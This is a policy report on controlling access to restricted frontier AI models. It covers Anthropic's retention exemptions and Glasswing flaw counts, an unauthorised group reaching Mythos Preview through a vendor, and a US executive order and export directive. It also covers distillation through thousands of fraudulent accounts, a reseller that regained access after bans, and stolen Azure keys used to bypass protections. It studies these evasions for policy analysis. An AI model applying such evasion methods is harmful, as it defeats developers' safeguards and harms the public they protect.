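InfoQ reported that Amazon Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts, but according to Anthropic's help page, AWS holds the retained data. If the help page is right, Anthropic sees less of its Bedrock traffic than InfoQ's report implied. Anthropic also said in its programme rules that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

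The strict retention rule lasted less than three months. Customers objected, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with the launch of the two models. This system is meant to keep automated safety monitoring while letting companies store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work without retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* noted that the change came a month after OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. The timing fits the worry that competition would weaken the rule, but it does not prove that OpenAI's move caused the change.

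The exemption leaves a gap in the Cyber Verification Program. Members must normally accept retention, but an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme for internal work without retention. On Bedrock, only exempt organisations can join for now. Real-time filters still check their requests, but the Red Team test shows that these filters stop little once Anthropic has relaxed them. Some of the members with the most freedom to attack systems may therefore have past requests that nobody can review.

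### Who counted the flaws

Anthropic said Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. The figure comes from an update with the same main title as the April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners examined their own software and Anthropic published the total, so no outside body checked the whole count. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

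Outside reviewers did check part of a separate scan in which Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the severe ones:

- 1,587, or 90.6%, were real flaws.
- 1,094, or 62.4%, were real and also deserved the high or critical rating.

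So the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. The partners' count of 10,000 findings may not contain the same error, because they assessed the findings themselves, but outsiders cannot correct the count if it does.

In October Anthropic raised the total sharply, reporting that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and that its own scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. According to ETV Bharat, the partner figures come from 33 reports by organisations that sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate extrapolates from a survey, and the partners who answered may have been those with the most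 to report.

A flaw remains a risk until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October, or about 7% of the flaws found. Companies do not always announce their patches, so the real share may be higher. Still, Anthropic (2026) conceded that month that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

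The counts also don't measure how much of the benefit came from restricting the model rather than building it. The most useful comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that vetted defenders gained something they could not have gained from the older model. The value of that head start depends on how well Anthropic kept everyone else from using the model.

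### The unauthorised access of April 2026

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group outside Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview regularly. The group met in a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) dated the first access to the day Anthropic announced the model, two weeks before Bloomberg's report. According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

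One member of the unauthorized group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group gained access to Mythos partly through that person's position. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, citing TechCrunch, says the group also used other methods. Any access the contractor needed for its work did not extend to the rest of the group.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the activity had reached its core systems or gone beyond the vendor. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports a firmer position, that Anthropic denied any of its systems were affected. A lack of evidence at the start of an investigation is only mildly reassuring, and neither account explains what the group did with the model.

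Anthropic does not appear to have published any later findings, so outsiders cannot confirm which vendor was involved, how many people used the model, when their access ended or whether anyone else had found the same route. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it had not noticed anything before Bloomberg did. If so, it missed two weeks of regular unauthorised use when it had only about 50 partner organisations to monitor.

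The threat of removal could not deter the Discord group either, because its members had no contract with Anthropic and were not on its list. The contractor's employee could lose a job, but the others risked little beyond losing their unauthorized access.

Even perfect vetting of Glasswing's partners might not have kept the group out, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A partner's contractors can create the same weakness. A bank that passes every check may hire a testing firm, which may hire freelancers, and the developer's check of the bank does not cover them.

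This problem grows with the number of organisations on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. If each of the 200 also gives access to one contractor with the same independent risk, the chance rises to 98%.

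Anthropic's current rules partly address this. An organisation with Red Team Access can add only people from the team named in its application, and an outside testing firm must apply separately. If a partner follows these rules, its contractors should therefore face their own checks. Anthropic's suppliers do not join through this programme, so the company has to set similar limits in its supply contracts, and outsiders cannot see whether it does.

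## The US government's trusted-partner list

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to work with the federal government to choose some of those users. By the end of the month, officials were giving OpenAI feedback on individual customers.

### What the order provides

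The order concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities cross a threshold. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set that threshold and develop a classified process for testing models against it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify.

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer taking part could:

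- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, so ordinary customers may wait longer. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

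The order sets no criteria for trusted partners and states only that their access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to help certain organisations get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have far fewer security staff than the launch partners Anthropic picked for Glasswing.

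Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control over when they launch. But the clause only means that the section creates no new power of this kind. Section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority, and the Commerce Department used some of it ten days later.

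Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a firm left off the list would need some other legal ground to challenge the decision.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received the export-control directive that took both models offline. It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

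Anthropic shut off access for every customer because it had no practical way to apply the directive's ban selectively, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

Even a good registry of organisations would not have solved this, because listing an organisation does not establish its employees' citizenship. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos 5, but a US bank on that list may employ engineers from a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality.

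Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

That account comes from a company with a product to defend, but the administration did not publish a competing one. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. He can't speak for the whole industry, but he said he had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

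### GPT-5.6 and the first approved customers

OpenAI was preparing its own release, GPT-5.6, at the time. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to a source quoted there, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

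OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June. About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI told Fortune that, to select customers, it shared names and the government gave feedback, and it expected the list to grow the following week (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

Accounts differ on how much say the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI notified the government. Roytburg and Nolan wrote that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether officials objected to anyone, or whether it could have admitted a customer over an objection. But it was limiting the release at the government's request, so it would have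 had little reason to ignore one.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. The administration did not explain why, according to PYMNTS. One possible reason is that a dangerous model limited to a few known users may do less harm than a safer one open to everybody.

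The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department, ran further tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported on 7 July that OpenAI had the government's approval, and the GPT-5.6 models went on general release on 9 July.

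| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to everyone | Selected users | Not released |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Not released |
| 26 June | Still off | Small approved group | Preview for about 20 customers |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, back worldwide the next day | Controls lifted | Preview continues |
| 9 July | No change | No change | Open to everyone |

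### Did the government give clearance?

A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to the order's clause on licensing.

The official's statement is hard to accept in Anthropic's case. The company could not lawfully serve foreign nationals until the Commerce Department lifted its directive, and lifting it was a form of permission. The statement fits OpenAI's case better, since OpenAI received a request and called its cooperation voluntary.

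It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Anthropic, its main competitor, had just withdrawn two products because of a government letter. Even in May, AI companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so that directive can't be the only reason OpenAI agreed.

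Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who has since criticised its decisions, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" regime, because the government has repurposed existing powers.

Knowing who made the decision matters more to a company waiting for access than the label does. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could not tell whether OpenAI had excluded it or an official had objected. OpenAI and the government could each attribute the decision to the other, and neither had published an appeals procedure.

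### The framework of August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that the administration would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

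Officials went through the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies learned of its contents only from leaks.

Most of those leaks appear in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. Officials from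 several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for launch.

These safeguards protect the model while the government has it. The leaks include no comparable safeguards for the trusted partners that receive it next and no criteria for becoming one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not respond.

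The framework excludes open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This exemption makes sense for a partner list, which can control access only to hosted models, but less sense for the 30-day review, which takes place before release, when the developer still has the only copy and could change its plans.

Some smaller developers dislike the exemption even though it spares them a review. Nolan reported that they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

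### How to join

By September, businesses wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the "trusted partner" programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but described widespread confusion about it outside the administration. There was no sign, there or elsewhere, of a public application form, an eligibility test or a deadline.

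Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advised companies that deploy AI models to watch how the government and developers define trusted partners, because the designation could affect when those companies receive new versions. It also suggested checking whether contracts with AI suppliers address government access. Companies can review their contracts now, but they cannot prepare to meet the criteria for trusted partners because nobody has published them.

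More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter in September asking it to publish the framework. The groups argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while the rest of the industry doesn't know what the framework says, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

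The administration's next steps concerned developers. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls, audits and outside evaluations. Days later, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both steps.

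At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no criteria for trusted partners, and the administration does not appear to have published any since September.

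A company that wants the US government's approval has one public route, which is to apply through a developer. The government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

### Security, secrecy and favouritism

The administration bases its case for intervening on the newest models' capabilities. The source who described the GPT-5.6 request to Axios said officials made it because of "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the companies had adequate safeguards. The administration also worries about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

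The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It supports some control over who gets such a model first, but doesn't by itself explain why applicants can't see the rules.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and the test material might help attackers. These reasons apply much less to the criteria for partners. Anthropic publishes several of its requirements for Red Team Access, and an impostor who reads them still has to meet them.

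The two developers accept a government role but object to this version. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It hoped to work out a repeatable process with the administration. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive did not meet that standard, and that applying the directive's reasoning to all developers would halt nearly every new release.

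Both companies would gain from predictable rules, and their trade association wants them too. PYMNTS reported that Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association spoke of a "real need for a formal process". But the largest developers have the most influence over an informal process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could read and comment on the draft framework, while the companies competing to become trusted partners could not.

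Critics mainly worry that officials could reward friends and punish opponents. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out", without a law or oversight.

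The events of June are weak evidence for or against the charge of favouritism. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, and some of Trump's allies blame Anthropic for raising the alarm about AI hacking. Both facts fit the charge. But Fable 5 was already on the market when officials heard of the jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 was not, so officials could still ask OpenAI to delay it. The names of the 20 preview customers would help outsiders judge, for example by showing how many were political donors or government contractors.

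Foreign customers object instead that the directive cut them off because of their nationality, whatever their security record. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". A European utility could pass every check in a developer's programme and still lose access overnight.

### What a state list adds to a private one

The government may know things about an applicant that a developer can't find out. An intelligence agency might know that a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that hackers have already broken into the company's network.

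A second check is worth much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. In the invented example from the opening section, a developer's screening admitted 5 malicious organisations and 9,751 honest ones. If the government screened those again using independent information, with the same error rates as the developer, it would reject on average 4.5 of the malicious organisations and 195 of the honest ones. That is about 43 honest organisations rejected for each malicious one, compared with between 4 and 5 in the first round. If officials only reread the developer's file, they would probably miss the same 5 malicious organisations.

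This drawback may be acceptable for a very dangerous model. But it makes an appeals process more important than in a private scheme, and harder to run, because officials may not be able to reveal the intelligence behind a refusal.

A government can also have more influence over access than a single developer. A firm that OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic, but officials who advise both companies could object to both applications. The government could also steer access towards defenders whom a developer would overlook, such as the rural hospitals in the order. Nothing public shows that the administration has done either. A single list for all developers would raise the question of whether an independent body should run it.

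Export controls are a blunt way for the government to police partners because they act on the developer. In June they cut off careful and careless users alike from two models. To remove one bad partner, the government would still have to either ask the developer to close an account or build a case against the partner itself. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whether or not they are on the list.

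The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract hackers. It also notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join.

### Whether partners accept binding principles

The public record does not show trusted partners promising the government anything. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when the government itself accesses a developer's model, but it sets no terms for a partner's access.

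The commitments officials obtained came from Anthropic. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he had lifted the export controls after the company agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. A power company using Mythos 5 made none of these promises, though Anthropic could report it for its behaviour. The September accord also applies to developers, not their customers.

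Partners therefore remain bound by whatever terms the developer puts in its contract, such as OpenAI's participant addendum. As far as outsiders can tell, the government's list has an admission check but no terms, ongoing checks or removal procedure of its own, so it falls short of the definition of a registry given at the start of this report.

Removal from such a list also soon stops being a penalty when the list governs only early access. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so a partner that misused the model in the first week risked losing privileged access only for the second, after which it could open an ordinary account. Removal would be a serious penalty only for models that are never fully released to the public, such as Mythos 5, or if it counted against the partner in later releases.

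The government could impose lasting obligations through its purchasing. WilmerHale expects that parts of the voluntary framework may move into procurement standards, contracts and industry-specific cybersecurity guidance. A defence contractor or a bank could then face written rules on how it uses frontier models, backed by a contract or a regulator. A software company with no government customers and no regulator would still answer only to the model's developer.

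## Fraudulent accounts, stolen keys and resellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government check organisations that apply under their own names. Other people get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by opening accounts under false identities, buying access from an unauthorised reseller, or using an API key stolen from a paying customer. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer's account.

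### The 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

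Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common technique. Anthropic accepts that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but it objected that these companies had copied a competitor's model, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and from a country where it does not sell Claude.

The companies got much of their access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

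This makes bans a weak deterrent. A network that loses one of 20,000 accounts loses 0.005% of its capacity until it opens another.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. A small software company could send 700 requests in a day, so most accounts would have looked ordinary on their own.

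Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts. It found variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability, such as coding. That suggests somebody is collecting training data. To identify them, Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical infrastructure and metadata (the information that accompanies a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

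DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and metadata linked them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

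Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. But it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. It already supported export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

The US government later supported this claim. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. (CISA is the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure.) The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation.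 It also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

### What happened after February

Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. Klein warned that there was no "immediate silver bullet".

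In September Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. The table combines its February figures with those in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
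| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime in September. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the figures cover different periods. Even so, DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure, which suggests that the first round of bans and tighter checks had not worked.

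Alibaba's campaign used just over 3,500 accounts, averaging about 43,000 exchanges each. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts all used one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single operation. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A usage cap could catch accounts like Alibaba's, but a cap low enough to catch Moonshot's would also affect many ordinary customers.

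Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded to Claude some questions that customers had asked its Kimi models and displayed the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek had done something similar. Some of the messages contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. If it hadn't, they became end users of Claude without knowing it and could hardly have followed Anthropic's rules.

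All seven companies targeted models on general release rather than the restricted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This is only mildly encouraging for restricted access, because the companies mostly wanted reasoning and coding data, which they could get from ordinary models, so they had less reason to seek access to Mythos.

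### Making stolen outputs less useful

On 12 October Anthropic announced new defences of a different kind. They mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers, because that text is the most valuable for training another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that these defences cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%.

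Anthropic now limits how reasoning data can move between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The data limits and the classifier reduce G, the gain from cheating, in the earlier deterrence condition p × L > G. They can work even when Anthropic does not know who controls an account.

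Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026). Some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic, based its results on internal evaluations, and does not know how long the defences will hold. If a 99% cut applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, the remaining data would still be worth about 1.5 million exchanges from before the safeguards, ten times DeepSeek's February total.

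Blocking also affects honest customers. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, so a customer that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model produced no answer.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a stolen dataset before the thief notices. It could also give bad answers to a wrongly suspected customer without any warning, whereas a customer whose request is blocked knows to complain.

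### Excluding companies by ownership

Anthropic had already tried in September 2025 to stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere to get around its regional ban on Claude. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Claude is unavailable, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions.

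OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) was therefore wrong to call Anthropic's restriction the first time a US AI company had limited sales there. Anthropic added a test that still applies when a Chinese company operates abroad.

One objection is that the rule ignores conduct. A Singaporean retailer with a Chinese parent loses access even if it only wants a chatbot for its customers. Anthropic replies that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. This concern is reasonable for a powerful model but much less persuasive for a shop's chatbot.

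A customer's location is easier to check than its ownership. Every request arrives from an internet address, and most accounts have a payment method. Both can mislead, but software can check them automatically and continuously. Nothing in a request shows who owns the company that sent it. To find out, someone has to obtain company records, trace the chain of shareholders, and repeat the work when shares change hands. A listed shareholder may also be holding the shares for someone else.

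Even accurate ownership records may not settle whether a firm is excluded. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a Singaporean software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the software firm, which is below the threshold. But it controls the software firm through the Dutch company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a method for calculating indirect ownership, although its emphasis on control suggests that Anthropic would exclude the firm.

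To apply the rule, the developer also has to know which company to investigate. The rule had been in force for more than five months when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, but the three companies had not opened accounts in their own names. The rule works best against companies that apply openly, and it gives Anthropic grounds to remove the others once it has identified them.

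### A reseller that came back

Resellers make it harder to identify the customer behind a request. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where it does not sell Claude. Some of the researchers had links to military institutions. The investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

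Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities to develop the platform, while the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. It is unclear whether those partners knew whom they were serving, but they were better placed than Anthropic to find out.

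The operator also began sending biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them. A refusal by Anthropic therefore did little to hinder the researchers if another model could do the work.

In a separate case, Anthropic found that what looked like one customer was a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic would have learned nothing about those customers by verifying the account holder's identity.

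### Microsoft and the stolen keys

A thief using a stolen API key appears to be a customer who has already passed the checks. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen customer keys to generate prohibited content through its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The keys had been exposed on public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

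Microsoft called the group Storm-2139. Information Security Buzz describes three roles within it: creators developed the tools, providers distributed them, and users generated the content. The content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The group also resold access.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the Eastern District of Virginia. It alleged violations of US law and of its own acceptable use policy and code of conduct, according to Security Affairs. It mainly alleged that the defendants had used stolen keys and bypassed technical protections to enter Microsoft's service without permission (Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*).

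The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group. The seizure helped the investigation. The Record reported that after the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some of the group's members began to blame one another, while others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on 27 February, named four of the defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleged that Yadegarnia controlled the website, code repositories and stolen keys. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming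 miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*. It was preparing criminal referrals in the US and abroad. Seven months after Microsoft discovered the misuse, the website had been seized, but no judgment against anyone had been reported.

Key theft has continued. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stealing a victim's AI keys from its software vendors. An attacker used one key for about three weeks against other organisations. The cyber programmes have stricter rules that would make a stolen key less useful, such as Anthropic's short-lived keys and OpenAI's approved internet addresses, but most ordinary API accounts are not subject to such rules.

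### Who is bound by the contract

A contract binds only those who agree to it. In the Azure case, the customers whose keys were stolen had a contract with Microsoft for those accounts, but the people using the keys did not. A strict contract can even make the victim responsible. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, holds customers responsible for all activity under their credentials.

Someone who opens an account under a false name accepts the developer's terms, but to enforce them in court the developer has to prove who that person is. If a reseller opened the account, its customers may not have accepted the terms at all. Flow-down terms cannot fix this, because a reseller that is breaking its own contract has little reason to impose them.

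The developer has even less control over access once someone has trained another model on the outputs. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use those capabilities without dealing with Anthropic.

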